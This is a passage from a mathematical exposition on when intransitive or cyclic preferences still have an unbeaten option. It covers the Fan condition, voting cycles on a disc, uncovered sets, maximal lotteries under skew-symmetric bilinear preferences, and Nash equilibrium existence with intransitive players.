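Each voter's own preferences are transitive and satisfy the Fan condition. The points that Ann prefers to x are those in the disc closer to (0, 1) than x is, and they form a convex set that does not contain x. The majority relation also has open lower sections, because if two voters are strictly closer to y than to x, they still are after x moves by a small enough amount.

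**The centre breaches the Fan condition.** The centre (0, 0) is at distance 1 from all three ideal points. The midpoint between Ann's and Cara's ideal points is about (0.43, 0.25), which is 0.87 from each of them, so Ann and Cara both prefer it to the centre. In the same way, Ann and Ben prefer (−0.43, 0.25), and Ben and Cara prefer (0, −0.5). The average of these three midpoints is (0, 0), so the centre lies in the convex hull of the points that beat it.

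The breach comes from combining the voters' preferences. For each pair of voters, the set of points that both prefer to the centre is convex. The majority's preferred set is the union of these three sets, which extend from the centre in three different directions.

**Every point loses to another.** Let x be any point in the disc. No point lies on all three sides of the triangle, so at least one side does not contain x. Let p be the point on that side nearest to x. Then p is closer than x to both ends of the side. For any end e other than p, the triangle formed by x, p and e has an angle of at least 90 degrees at p, so its longest side is the one from x to e. The voters with ideal points at the two ends therefore both prefer p to x, so p beats x.

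For example, Ann's ideal point lies on two sides, but not on the side between Ben's and Cara's. The nearest point on that side is (0, −0.5). Ben's and Cara's ideal points are each 0.87 from it and 1.73 from Ann's, so Ben and Cara both prefer it and outvote her.

**There is a cycle.** Let a be the point (0.5, 0.2), and rotate it anticlockwise around the centre by 120° to get b and by 240° to get c. The table gives the squared distance from each point to each voter's ideal point. Voters prefer points with smaller distances.

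| Option | Approximate position | Ann | Ben | Cara |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.89 | 2.36 | 0.62 |
| b | (−0.42, 0.33) | 0.62 | 0.89 | 2.36 |
| c | (−0.08, −0.53) | 2.36 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

Ann and Ben prefer b to a, Ben and Cara prefer c to b, and Ann and Cara prefer a to c. This is Condorcet's paradox, with positions on a plane instead of an arbitrary list of rankings.

An option can be beaten even if the Fan condition holds there. Nothing is better for Ann than her ideal point, so the only points that beat it are those that Ben and Cara both prefer. These points form a convex set that does not contain Ann's ideal point, so the Fan condition holds at her ideal point. In the x² example, the condition fails almost everywhere, yet two options are unbeaten. The number of breaches is therefore a poor guide to whether an equilibrium exists.

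The breaches at 0 in the x² example and at the centre of the disc also have the same geometry, with improvements all around the point. Bueno, Cotrina and García (2023), in *Existence and uniqueness of maximal elements for preference relations*, use the normal cone at x, which is the set of vectors that make an angle of at least 90° with the direction from x to every improvement. When the Fan condition holds at x and there are finitely many dimensions, this cone contains a nonzero vector, because some line or plane through x has all the improvements on one side of it or on the line or plane itself. At 0 and at the centre, the cone contains only the zero vector because improvements lie in every direction.

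Someone who leaves 0 for a number with a larger square never has a reason to go back, while the committee can go from a to b to c and back to a. Deriving a cycle from a breach requires further assumptions about preferences near it, which are the subject of Schofield's local version of the theory.

### Looking for the smallest preferred set

Fan's theorem and the Bergstrom–Walker theorem have the same conclusion, but their assumptions neither imply nor exclude each other. Several economists have looked for a single argument that proves both.

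*General conditions for the existence of maximal elements via the uncovered set* (Duggan, 2011) starts with covering, an idea from voting theory. Miller (2006) says that x covers y if x beats y and everything that y beats. Duggan instead compares options by what beats them. If P(x) is the set of options that beat x, then x is uncovered when there is no option y for which P(y) is a proper subset of P(x).

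On a compact menu, open lower sections are enough for an uncovered option to exist. The proof has two steps:

1. **For each x, the options y with P(y) inside P(x) form a closed set.** If P(y) is not inside P(x), some option z beats y but not x. By open lower sections, z also beats everything close to y. So no option close to y has its preferred set inside P(x) either.
2. **Some preferred set is as small as possible.** We rank y at least as high as x when P(y) lies inside P(x). This ranking is transitive even if the original preference is not. Alexander Wallace proved in 1945 that a transitive ranking of this kind has a maximal element on a compact set if, for each x, the options that rank at least as high as x form a closed set.

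The argument uses neither acyclicity nor the Fan condition, so it also applies to the three voters, where the centre is uncovered although other points beat it. To check this, let y be any other point. The squared distances from y to the three ideal points add up to 3 plus three times its squared distance from the centre, so at least one voter is more than 1 away from y. If two voters are, they prefer the centre to y, so the centre beats y but not itself. If only Ann is, then either Ben or Cara must be at least 0.86 from y, because their ideal points are 1.73 apart. Suppose it is Ben. The point (−0.5, 0.13), on the side between Ann's ideal point and Ben's, is 1 from Ann's and 0.73 from Ben's, so they both prefer it to y. But it does not beat the centre, because Ann is indifferent between the two and Cara is closer to the centre. The remaining cases follow by symmetry. In every case, some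 point beats y but not the centre, so P(y) is not inside the centre's preferred set.

To conclude that an uncovered option is unbeaten, we need an assumption about the preference itself, and transitivity is enough. Suppose x is uncovered but some y beats it. By transitivity, everything that beats y also beats x, so P(y) lies inside P(x). P(y) is also strictly smaller, because y belongs to P(x) but not to P(y). This contradicts the assumption that x is uncovered.

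Duggan uses a much weaker assumption, the finite subordination property, which relaxes both acyclicity and the convexity assumptions in earlier theorems. Under this property, every uncovered option is unbeaten. The resulting theorem generalises Yannelis and Prabhakar's result on the Fan condition, and Duggan uses it to extend Fan's lemma and Browder's fixed-point theorem.

This connects the two routes. If a menu has an unbeaten option, the uncovered options are exactly the unbeaten ones, because the empty set is contained in every other set. But the hard part is still to show that the smallest preferred set is empty, meaning that an unbeaten option exists, and Duggan needs the subordination property to do so.

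*Unified Treatment of the Problem of Existence of Maximal Elements* (Llinares, 1995) generalises convexity by replacing ordinary averages with an abstract structure called an mc-space. It states one existence result that includes both the convex and the acyclic cases. *Maximal elements of non necessarily acyclic binary relations* (1992) allows cycles and does not require convexity. It replaces the original preference with a new, acyclic one, some of whose maximal elements characterise those of the original.

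### Extending the acyclic route

Quartieri uses the smallest-set argument to unify the results for acyclic preferences, but not Fan's theorem. The method replaces P(x) with C(x), the set of all options that can be reached from x through a chain of improvements. If the preference is acyclic, x is never in C(x). If the preference has open lower sections, so does the relation "can be reached from".

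This relation is transitive, so the argument above gives an option x for which C(x) is empty. Since P(x) lies inside C(x), x is unbeaten. The Bergstrom–Walker theorem therefore follows from the result Wallace proved about thirty years earlier.

The argument still works if we replace open lower sections with a weaker assumption, that for each x, the options y with C(y) inside C(x) form a closed set. Quartieri calls this assumption, combined with a consistency requirement, the W-property. When no two options beat each other, the consistency requirement is acyclicity.

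For example, suppose someone prefers one non-empty basket of goods to another exactly when it has the same proportions and more than twice as much of each good, and prefers any non-empty basket to an empty one. This preference is transitive but lacks open lower sections, because after even a tiny change in the proportions of the worse basket, neither basket is preferred to the other. But for a non-empty basket x, the options y with C(y) inside C(x) are x itself and all larger baskets with the same proportions. These form a closed set, so every compact menu has an unbeaten basket.

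A still weaker version of the W-property covers lexicographic preferences. Someone with these preferences compares options on one attribute, such as safety, and considers a second, such as price, only to break ties. Lexicographic preferences also lack open lower sections, since any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any difference in price.

### Conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient

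None of the assumptions so far is necessary for an unbeaten option to exist on one given menu. In *Maximality with or without binariness*, Alcantud discusses a necessary and sufficient condition from Rodríguez-Palmero and García-Lapresta (2002). It applies to any preference on a compact menu, with or without cycles, as long as no option beats itself.

As before, C(y) is the set of options reachable from y through a chain of improvements. The condition is that whenever some option beats x, there is an option y and a neighbourhood N of x such that every option in C(y) directly beats every option in N.

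The condition is necessary because, if the menu has an unbeaten option, we can choose it as y for every x. C(y) is then empty, so the condition holds trivially.

To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose it holds but every option loses to another. By compactness, finitely many of the neighbourhoods cover the menu, say N₁, …, Nₙ, with corresponding options y₁, …, yₙ. Among the sets C(y₁), …, C(yₙ), choose a set C(yᵢ) that strictly contains none of the others. Something beats yᵢ, so C(yᵢ) has a member z. Since z lies in one of the neighbourhoods, say Nₖ, everything in C(yₖ) beats z. Everything that beats z can be reached from yᵢ through z, so it belongs to C(yᵢ). Therefore C(yₖ) lies inside C(yᵢ), and by the choice of C(yᵢ) the two sets are equal. But then z is in C(yₖ), so z beats itself, which is impossible.

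For acyclic preferences, the condition can be weaker. The members of C(y) only have to be reachable from everything in N by a chain of improvements, rather than beat everything in N directly. Open lower sections imply this version, because if w beats x, then w also beats everything in some neighbourhood of x, and anything reachable from w is reachable from that neighbourhood through w. Alcantud adds an intermediate result for preferences that have no cycles of k or fewer options but may have longer ones. In this result, the chains from N can have at most k steps.

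These conditions settle the question in principle, but they do not replace Fan's theorem. In the thermostat example, the easiest way to verify the condition is to choose 20 degrees as y, which requires already knowing that 20 degrees is unbeaten. Fan's theorem guarantees that an unbeaten setting exists without requiring anyone to find it first.

Alcantud argues that topology is not essential to the question. Whether an option is unbeaten depends only on the preference, not on which options count as close to each other, so we can choose the topology to suit the problem. Suppose z is unbeaten, and let the open sets be the whole menu and every set that does not contain z. The menu is then compact, because the only open set containing z is the whole menu, so every open cover must include it. Alcantud's continuity conditions also hold. An unbeaten option therefore exists exactly when some topology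 meets these conditions, but the proof constructs that topology from the unbeaten option.

Quartieri's necessary and sufficient condition for an unbeaten option on every compact menu has the same limitation. It allows both the choice of open sets and the extension of the preference to vary from menu to menu. The more demanding condition that covers lexicographic preferences fixes one choice for all menus, and Quartieri leaves open whether that condition is also necessary.

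Most familiar assumptions about preferences, including acyclicity and transitivity, forbid certain patterns of comparisons. Acyclicity is necessary and sufficient for every finite menu to have a maximal element. In *On the existence of maximal elements*, Kukushkin proves that no condition that forbids patterns is both necessary and sufficient for compact menus in finite-dimensional space.

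## Cyclic preferences over lotteries that still leave an unbeaten option

An agent with rock-paper-scissors preferences has no unbeaten option when the menu contains only the three objects, which do not form a convex set. The menu becomes convex if the agent can also choose any lottery over the objects, such as a coin toss between rock and paper. A lottery gives each object a probability, and the probabilities sum to one, so the lotteries over three objects form a triangle. Each corner is a lottery that gives one object for certain, and the coin toss between rock and paper is the midpoint of one side.

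The agent's preferences over these lotteries must still satisfy the Fan condition. One family of preferences always does, whatever cycles the agent has among the sure objects.

### Skew-symmetric bilinear preferences

An agent has skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) preferences if there is a function φ such that they prefer lottery q to lottery p exactly when φ(q, p) > 0. We can think of φ(q, p) as the margin by which q beats p. The function must have two properties:

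- It is skew-symmetric, meaning that φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q). If q beats p by 2, then p has a margin of −2 over q.
- It is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each argument. The margin of a mixture over p is the weighted average of the margins of its ingredients over p, and the same holds when the mixture is in second place.

The margins between sure options therefore determine all the others. If p(a) is the probability of a under p, then

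φ(p, q) = Σ p(a) q(b) φ(a, b),

where the sum runs over all pairs of sure options a and b. This is the average margin when someone draws one option from p and, independently, another from q.

For example, suppose rock beats scissors by 1, paper beats rock by 2, and scissors beats paper by 3. The table gives the margin of each row over each column.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
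| Rock | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Paper | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Scissors | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Germain Kreweras used preferences of this kind to study games in 1961. According to *Choice-Nash Equilibria* (Alcantud and Alós-Ferrer, 2002), he showed that games whose players have such preferences still have a Nash equilibrium. Peter Fishburn characterised these preferences in 1982 and devoted a chapter to them in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (1988).

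The standard theory of choice under risk, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatised in 1947, assumes that preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and continuous. It also assumes independence, which means that an agent prefers p to q exactly when they prefer a coin toss between p and r to a coin toss between q and r, for any third lottery r. An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms maximises expected utility. SSB preferences are complete and continuous but can violate transitivity and independence.

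Expected utility is the special case in which φ(q, p) = u(q) − u(p). Margins then add up along a chain, so if b beats a by 2 and c beats b by 3, c beats a by 5. The margins around a cycle must sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive.

The rock-paper-scissors agent also violates independence. They prefer paper to rock, but they prefer a coin toss between rock and scissors to one between paper and scissors. The paper-scissors toss has a margin of (2 − 3 − 1 + 0)/4 = −0.5 over the rock-scissors toss. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) point out in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* that an SSB agent who satisfies independence must have transitive preferences, and is then an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

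SSB preferences can also describe some behaviour that expected utility cannot. In experiments going back to Slovic and Lichtenstein in 1968, many people chose a bet with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, yet set a lower selling price on the bet they had chosen. They prefer a sum of money between their two prices to the bet they chose, and that bet to the other one, but do not prefer the sum to the other bet, so their preferences are intransitive. Hara and colleagues credit Fishburn with showing in 1984 that SSB preferences allow this pattern.

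Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, derive the SSB form from the axioms of continuity, convexity and symmetry. Convexity requires that, for any lottery p, the sets of lotteries better than p, worse than p, at least as good as p and at most as good as p are all convex. Symmetry requires the indifference lines in a triangle of lotteries to be parallel or to meet at a single point. Fishburn was unsure whether symmetry was a testable hypothesis or closer to a convention, but an unbeaten lottery exists whether or not symmetry holds.

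### Why some lottery is unbeaten

For a fixed lottery p, the margin of q over p is the sum of q(a)φ(a, p) over all sure options a, which is linear in the probabilities of q. With three sure options, the lotteries with zero margin over p lie on a straight line across the triangle, and P(p) is everything strictly to one side of it. With more options, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line, and P(p) is the part of the lottery set in an open half-space. The only exception is when every sure option has zero margin over p, which makes P(p) empty.

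Skew-symmetry gives φ(p, p) = −φ(p, p), so φ(p, p) = 0. So p lies on the dividing line, outside P(p). Since P(p) is also convex, the Fan condition holds.

For example, the margin of q over rock is 2q(paper) − q(scissors), so an agent who has rock prefers every lottery in which paper is more than half as likely as scissors. Rock is on the boundary of this set of lotteries.

The preference also has open lower sections, because the lotteries that q beats are those p for which φ(q, p) > 0, and these lie in an open half-space too. If there are finitely many sure options, the set of lotteries is compact and convex, so by Fan's theorem some lottery is unbeaten. Economists call this a maximal lottery.

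The proof does not need full skew-symmetry. *Bilinear utility and a threshold structure for nontransitive preferences* replaces it with two weaker requirements, that φ(p, p) is never positive and that no two lotteries beat each other. Then p is outside its preferred half-space, so a maximal lottery still exists. *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* describes another generalisation, in which φ only has to be linear in its first argument. This is enough to make each P(p) a half-space that excludes p.

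### The maximal lottery for an unequal cycle

In the example, let x, y and z be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. The sure objects have the following margins over the lottery:

- Rock: z − 2y
- Paper: 2x − 3z
- Scissors: 3y − x

Any other lottery's margin is a weighted average of these three, so the lottery is maximal exactly when none of them is positive. This requires z ≤ 2y, 3y ≤ x and 2x ≤ 3z. Together these give z ≤ 2y ≤ 2x/3 ≤ z, so all the inequalities are equalities, and x = 3y and z = 2y. Since the probabilities sum to one, the only maximal lottery is rock 1/2, paper 1/6 and scissors 1/3.

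| Challenger | Margin over the maximal lottery |
| --- | --- |
| Rock | (0 × 1/2) − (2 × 1/6) + (1 × 1/3) = 0 |
| Paper | (2 × 1/2) + (0 × 1/6) − (3 × 1/3) = 0 |
| Scissors | −(1 × 1/2) + (3 × 1/6) + (0 × 1/3) = 0 |

No sure object beats the lottery, so no mixture of sure objects does either. With equal probabilities, scissors would beat the lottery by (−1 + 3 + 0)/3 = 2/3.

In a three-way cycle, each object's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Rock has the narrowest win but gets the highest probability, because only rock beats scissors, which has the widest win.

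The maximal lottery ties with every other lottery, so every indifference line passes through it. The direction of improvement rotates around this point, much as it does for the agent on the disc who always wants to move clockwise.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors and the loser pays the winner the margin in the table. This game is symmetric because both players have the same choices and payoffs, and zero-sum because whatever one wins the other loses. A mixed strategy is a lottery over the three objects, and φ(p, q) is the average amount a player wins by using p against q.

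If p is a maximal lottery, then φ(q, p) ≤ 0 for every q, so φ(p, q) ≥ 0. A player who uses p at least breaks even on average against any opponent. No strategy can guarantee more, because the opponent could use the same strategy, and φ(p, p) = 0. The maximal lotteries are therefore exactly the optimal strategies.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that in a finite zero-sum game, the most the first player can guarantee equals the least the second player can hold them to. In a symmetric game both amounts are zero, because the first player can use a maximal lottery to guarantee at least zero, and the second can use the same lottery to hold the first to at most zero. Conversely, any strategy that guarantees the first player zero is a maximal lottery. So for symmetric games, the minimax theorem is equivalent to the existence of a maximal lottery.

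The theorem for other finite zero-sum games follows by making them symmetric. Suppose the first player wins A(i, j) when the moves are i and j. Let each player choose one move for each role, and let them play twice, swapping roles. Someone who chooses (i, j) against (i′, j′) wins A(i, j′) − A(i′, j) in total, which is skew-symmetric. A maximal lottery over such pairs gives a mixed strategy for each role. The lottery never loses on average, so its first-role strategy guarantees at least as much as the most its second-role strategy can concede. It cannot guarantee more, so the two amounts are equal.

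The link to games also makes maximal lotteries easy to compute, since linear programming solves zero-sum games.

### When no lottery is unbeaten

The result requires lotteries to be on the menu, and allowing only some of them may not be enough. If the agent can choose any lottery over two of the three objects but none over all three, the menu is the boundary of the triangle. The maximal lottery is inside the triangle, so every lottery on the boundary loses to some sure object, and the menu has no unbeaten option.

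An unbeaten lottery still exists if a restriction leaves the menu compact and convex. Suppose rock can have a probability of at most 1/4. The lottery with rock at 1/4 and scissors at 3/4 is unbeaten. Rock has a margin of 3/4 over it, scissors −1/4 and paper −7/4. Any available lottery puts at least 3/4 of its probability on scissors and paper, so its margin is at most (1/4 × 3/4) − (3/4 × 1/4) = 0.

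With infinitely many sure options, there may be no maximal lottery. Suppose the options are the whole numbers and each number beats every smaller one by 1. For any lottery, some number is large enough that the lottery will probably produce a smaller one, and that number beats the lottery. *Continuous SSB representation of preferences* (Pištěk, 2018) gives topological conditions under which a maximal lottery exists even with infinitely many sure options.

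Whether an unbeaten option exists also depends on preferences over the lotteries. Suppose an agent has the usual rock-paper-scissors cycle but hates leaving things to chance. They prefer every sure object to every genuine lottery and are indifferent between genuine lotteries. Each sure object loses to another, and each genuine lottery loses to all three, so no option is unbeaten. The preference has open lower sections, but the Fan condition fails at every genuine lottery because each one is an average of sure objects that all beat it.

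The theorem does not require full linearity, since the Fan condition is enough. But we cannot infer from an agent's preferences over sure options whether its preferences over lotteries satisfy the Fan condition.

### Keeping independence instead

Hara and colleagues study affine relations, which are preferences over lotteries that satisfy the independence axiom and count each lottery as at least as good as itself, but need not be transitive. The only preferences that are both affine and SSB are those of expected-utility maximisers, so affine relations do not generalise SSB preferences.

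If a preference relation is affine and contains a cycle, every lottery over the objects in the cycle is beaten by another. Suppose an agent has the rock-paper-scissors cycle. Any lottery over the three objects gives at least one of them a positive probability. By independence, the agent would prefer a lottery that moves that probability to the object that beats it.

The Fan condition fails at lotteries that include all three objects. Shifting a small probability from rock to paper, from paper to scissors, or from scissors to rock improves such a lottery, but if the three shifts are equal in size, the average of the resulting lotteries is the original one.

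Hara and colleagues prove that if an affine relation is complete, continuous and has no cycles even among lotteries, and the set of sure options is compact, then some *sure* option is at least as good as every lottery. They represent the agent as a committee of expected-utility maximisers. The agent strictly prefers lottery p to lottery q when every member of some coalition within the committee does. If there are no cycles, the coalitions can be chosen so that one member belongs to all of them. That member strictly prefers no lottery to their favourite sure option, so no coalition can agree to replace it.

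When three expected-utility maximisers vote over lotteries, the majority preference is also an affine relation, with the three pairs of voters as the coalitions. If the voters have the rankings in Condorcet's paradox, every lottery loses to another by majority vote. Brandl and Brandt credit Richard Zeckhauser with pointing out in 1969 that majority rule over lotteries may leave no lottery unbeaten.

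### Maximal lotteries as a voting rule

A group can avoid this problem if it compares lotteries by their expected majority margin instead of voting on them directly. Let φ(a, b) be the number of voters who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a, and extend φ to lotteries by bilinearity. The group's preference is then SSB, so a maximal lottery exists. If one option beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. In Condorcet's paradox, the maximal lottery gives each option probability 1/3.

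This rule compares lotteries p and q by drawing one option from each and picking a voter at random. The group prefers p if the voter is more likely to prefer the option from p than the option from q.

Brandl and Brandt apply the rule to 100 delegates who must divide a budget. The delegates rank four proposals as follows:

| Delegates | Ranking, best first |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
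| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. D beats B by 10 but loses to both A and C by 80. The maximal lottery gives A and B probability 1/6 each and C probability 2/3, and D loses to it by 65 votes on average.

In this case, the delegates can average the proposals in the same proportions instead of drawing lots. The averaged budget gives 25% to education, 26.7% to transport, 30% to health and 18.3% to the military.

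The three voters on the disc in the earlier example also had a convex menu, but no point was unbeaten. The difference is that each voter judged every compromise by its distance from their own ideal point before voting on it. Brandl and Brandt instead assume that each delegate's ranking of the four proposals determines their preferences over all mixtures. They acknowledge that this assumption cannot account for diminishing returns to spending or for departments whose work is complementary. These are serious omissions for a budget, so the rule is easier to defend when the mixtures are actual lotteries.

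The case for the rule comes from Arrow's impossibility theorem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if there are at least three options and voters can rank them in any way, only a dictatorship satisfies three conditions:

- The group's preferences are complete and transitive.
- The group follows any unanimous preference.
- The group's preferences among some options depend only on the voters' preferences among those options.

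Brandl and Brandt replace the first condition with the SSB axioms, for both the voters and the group. They also require the rule to treat all voters equally and to allow a wide range of individual preferences. They apply Arrow's third condition only to menus that contain every lottery over some set of options. With at least five options, adding up the margins is the only rule that satisfies these requirements. No rule would satisfy them if the third condition had to hold for every convex menu.

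The theorem also requires each voter to prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to produce the better result, so the rule cannot reflect how strongly anyone prefers one sure option to another.

Such voters can have cyclic preferences over lotteries even if their ranking of the sure options is transitive. Suppose someone ranks a above b, b above c, and c above d, and compares these lotteries:

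- p gives c for certain.
- q gives a with probability 2/5 and d with probability 3/5.
- r gives b with probability 3/5 and d with probability 2/5.

They prefer p to q, because c is better than d and q gives d three times in five. They prefer r to p, because r gives b three times in five. But they also prefer q to r, because q does better with probability 0.40 (whenever it gives a), while r does better with probability 0.36 (when it gives b and q gives d). These preferences form a cycle, although getting a for certain beats all three lotteries. Brandl and Brandt cite a large experimental study by Butler and Pogrebna (2018) that found significant evidence for preferences of this kind.

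### An unbeaten lottery that beats nothing

The maximal lottery in the rock-paper-scissors example neither beats nor loses to any other lottery, and the same holds for any maximal lottery p that gives every option a positive probability. No option has a positive margin over p, and the average of these margins, weighted by p's probabilities, is φ(p, p) = 0. Each margin must therefore be zero, so the agent is indifferent between p and every other lottery.

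This makes it odd to call the lottery the agent's best choice. Someone who has rock or anything else does not strictly prefer to exchange it for the maximal lottery, so an agent who only makes strictly preferred swaps will never reach the lottery unless they start there.

Brandl and Brandt agree that this kind of maximal element is unusual, but they attribute it to the contrived example, since it only arises when the lottery includes every option. In the budget example, the chosen mixture beats D and every mixture that includes D, but it ties with A, B, C and all mixtures of those three. The objection therefore applies to the proposals that were in serious contention.

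A better reply is that if the agent chooses once from the whole menu in the rock-paper-scissors example, the maximal lottery is the only choice that doesn't leave them preferring another available option. Brandl and Brandt also show that choosing unbeaten options from convex menus is consistent in two ways. An option chosen from a large menu is still chosen from any smaller menu that contains it, and an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen from the convex hull of their union.

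They use the same point against the money pump, which offers the agent one pair of objects at a time and never the full set of lotteries. With the full set available, the agent could choose the maximal lottery and would have no reason to trade it away, at least until the lottery is drawn and the agent holds a sure object. This reply does not help an agent who already has rock and can only make strictly preferred swaps.

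## Nash equilibrium with intransitive players

A maximal lottery solves a symmetric zero-sum game because a single relation describes both players' interests. In most games, the players want different things, and what each wants depends on what the others do. An existence theorem must therefore combine several preferences, any of which might be intransitive.

Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2018) point out in *Nash and Bayes–Nash equilibria in strategic-form games with intransitivities* that intransitive preferences arise naturally when the players are groups that act collectively. A firm whose three directors vote on every decision can have the cyclic preferences of Condorcet's paradox, even if each director's ranking is transitive.

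Suppose there are n players, and player i chooses a strategy xᵢ from a compact convex set Xᵢ in finitely many dimensions. A profile x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists everyone's choices. Let Pᵢ(x) be the set of strategies that player i strictly prefers to xᵢ when the other players keep their strategies in x. The profile x is a Nash equilibrium if every Pᵢ(x) is empty.

An equilibrium exists if each player i's preferences satisfy two assumptions. The first is the Fan condition, which says that xᵢ is never in Con Pᵢ(x). The second is that Pᵢ is lower hemi-continuous, so that when the profile changes slightly, player i still has an improvement close to any improvement they had before. Neither assumption requires player i's preferences to be transitive.

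### Pooling the players' improvements

To apply Fan's theorem, we use the pooled relation over strategy profiles. A profile y beats x if they differ only in one player i's strategy and yᵢ belongs to Pᵢ(x), so the maximal elements are the Nash equilibria. The menu is the set of all profiles, which is compact and convex because each Xᵢ is.

**The pooled relation satisfies the Fan condition.** Suppose x were a weighted average of profiles that beat it. Choose a player i who makes at least one of these improvements, and let w be the total weight on i's improvements. In the rest of the profiles, someone else has moved and player i still plays xᵢ. Player i's strategy in the average is therefore

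wȳ + (1 − w)xᵢ,

where ȳ is a weighted average of strategies in Pᵢ(x). Since the average profile is x, this expression equals xᵢ, and so ȳ = xᵢ. But then xᵢ belongs to Con Pᵢ(x), which the assumption about player i rules out.

For example, suppose two players both choose 0.5. Player 1 would rather move to 0.7 or 0.9, and player 2 would rather move to 0.2, so the profiles (0.7, 0.5), (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.2) all beat (0.5, 0.5). No average of these three profiles equals (0.5, 0.5), because any weight on the first two raises the first coordinate above 0.5, and putting all the weight on the third makes the second coordinate 0.2.

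The pooled relation does not have open lower sections. The profile (0.7, 0.5) beats (0.5, 0.5) but not (0.5, 0.51), because both players would have to move to get from (0.5, 0.51) to (0.7, 0.5). The problem arises no matter how well behaved the individual preferences are. Border's weaker assumption, the local intersection property, also fails, because no single profile is one player's move away from every profile near (0.5, 0.5).

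Lower hemi-continuity does carry over to the pooled relation. If player 2 moves from 0.5 to 0.51, player 1 still has an improvement close to 0.7, say 0.69. So (0.69, 0.51), which is close to (0.7, 0.5), beats (0.5, 0.51). In finitely many dimensions, Fan's theorem needs only lower hemi-continuity, so the pooled relation has a maximal element and the game has a Nash equilibrium. Bergstrom's *The Existence of Maximal Elements and Equilibria in the Absence of Transitivity* generalises Nash's theorem.

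John Nash's theorem of 1950 is the special case in which each player has finitely many pure strategies, can choose any lottery over them, and maximises expected utility. It cannot be proved by assuming acyclicity, because in matching pennies, the two-coin game described earlier, the improving moves form a cycle even when the players can mix. The Bergstrom–Walker theorem therefore does not apply, although both players are perfectly rational. The Fan condition does hold, and in equilibrium both players play heads with probability 1/2.

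### Choosing improvements continuously

David Gale and Andreu Mas-Colell reached a similar result in 1975 without pooling. Their argument treats the players separately until the last step.

Let Uᵢ be the set of profiles at which player i has some improvement. Lower hemi-continuity makes this set open. On Uᵢ, Michael's selection theorem provides a continuous function fᵢ that picks one point of Con Pᵢ(x) for each x. Player i responds to a profile x in Uᵢ by moving to fᵢ(x). Outside Uᵢ, player i has no improvement, so every strategy in Xᵢ counts as an acceptable response.

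Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends Brouwer's to responses that are sets. It requires the sets to be non-empty and convex, and their graph to be closed, which means that if a sequence of profiles and acceptable responses to them converge, the limiting response is acceptable at the limiting profile. The graph is closed because the response varies continuously inside Uᵢ and includes every strategy outside Uᵢ, so any limit there is acceptable. By Kakutani's theorem, some profile x is an acceptable response to itself. If x were in Uᵢ for any player, then xᵢ = fᵢ(x) would lie in Con Pᵢ(x), contrary to the Fan condition. So no player has an improvement at x.

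Yannelis and Prabhakar note that the fixed-point form of the lower hemi-continuous theorem is implicit in Gale and Mas-Colell's paper. For the games above, the two arguments prove the same thing, but the selection argument can also handle restrictions on what the players may do.

### When one player's choices limit another's

Two farmers draw water from a tank that holds one unit, so neither can take more than the other leaves. In a generalised game like this one, each player i can choose only from a set Kᵢ(x) that depends on the profile x. A profile x is an equilibrium if, for every player i, xᵢ is in Kᵢ(x) and no strategy in Kᵢ(x) is in Pᵢ(x). If both farmers always want more water, every division that empties the tank is an equilibrium.

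Gérard Debreu introduced such games in 1952 for players with utility functions. Wayne Shafer and Hugo Sonnenschein removed the utility functions in 1975. Their theorem says that an equilibrium exists if:

- each Xᵢ is non-empty, compact and convex,
- each Kᵢ(x) is non-empty, closed and convex, and varies continuously with x,
- each Pᵢ has an open graph, and
- xᵢ is never in Con Pᵢ(x).

The proof defines a score for each player. The score of a strategy yᵢ at x is the distance from the pair (x, yᵢ) to the nearest pair at which player i does not prefer the strategy to their current one. Because the graph of Pᵢ is open, the score is positive if yᵢ is in Pᵢ(x); otherwise it is zero. The score is continuous, so we can maximise it over Kᵢ(x) and take the convex hull of the maximisers as player i's response.

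Kakutani's theorem then gives a profile x at which every xᵢ is an average of top-scoring strategies, and xᵢ lies in Kᵢ(x) because Kᵢ(x) is convex. If the top score were positive, all the top-scoring strategies would be in Pᵢ(x), and xᵢ would be in Con Pᵢ(x), contrary to assumption. So the top score is zero, and no strategy available to player i is an improvement. The score can represent a preference cycle, which a utility function cannot, because it depends on player i's current strategy as well as the alternative.

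An equilibrium may not exist if the limits on a player's choices jump as the other players' choices change, even when preferences are well behaved. Suppose two players each choose a number from 0 to 1. Player 1 wants to match player 2's number. Player 2 wants as large a number as possible, but must choose 0 whenever player 1's number is 0.5 or more. If player 1 chooses a number below 0.5, player 2 chooses 1, so player 1 wants a higher number. If player 1 chooses 0.5 or more, player 2 must choose 0, so player 1 wants a lower number. There is no equilibrium, although both players have continuous utility functions that are quasiconcave in their own choices.

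Yannelis and Prabhakar extend the theorem to infinite-dimensional strategy sets and a countably infinite list of players. Shafer and Sonnenschein's proof does not cover this case, because taking convex hulls in infinite dimensions can destroy the closed graph. Borglin and Keiding's alternative proof from 1976 intersects one open set per player, and an intersection of infinitely many open sets need not be open. Yannelis and Prabhakar return to the selection argument, with open lower sections for both the preferences and the limits. They average improvements using continuous weights, only finitely many of which are positive near any profile, instead of using Michael's theorem. For this step they assume that each strategy set's topology comes from a metric, and they leave open whether the theorem holds without such an assumption.

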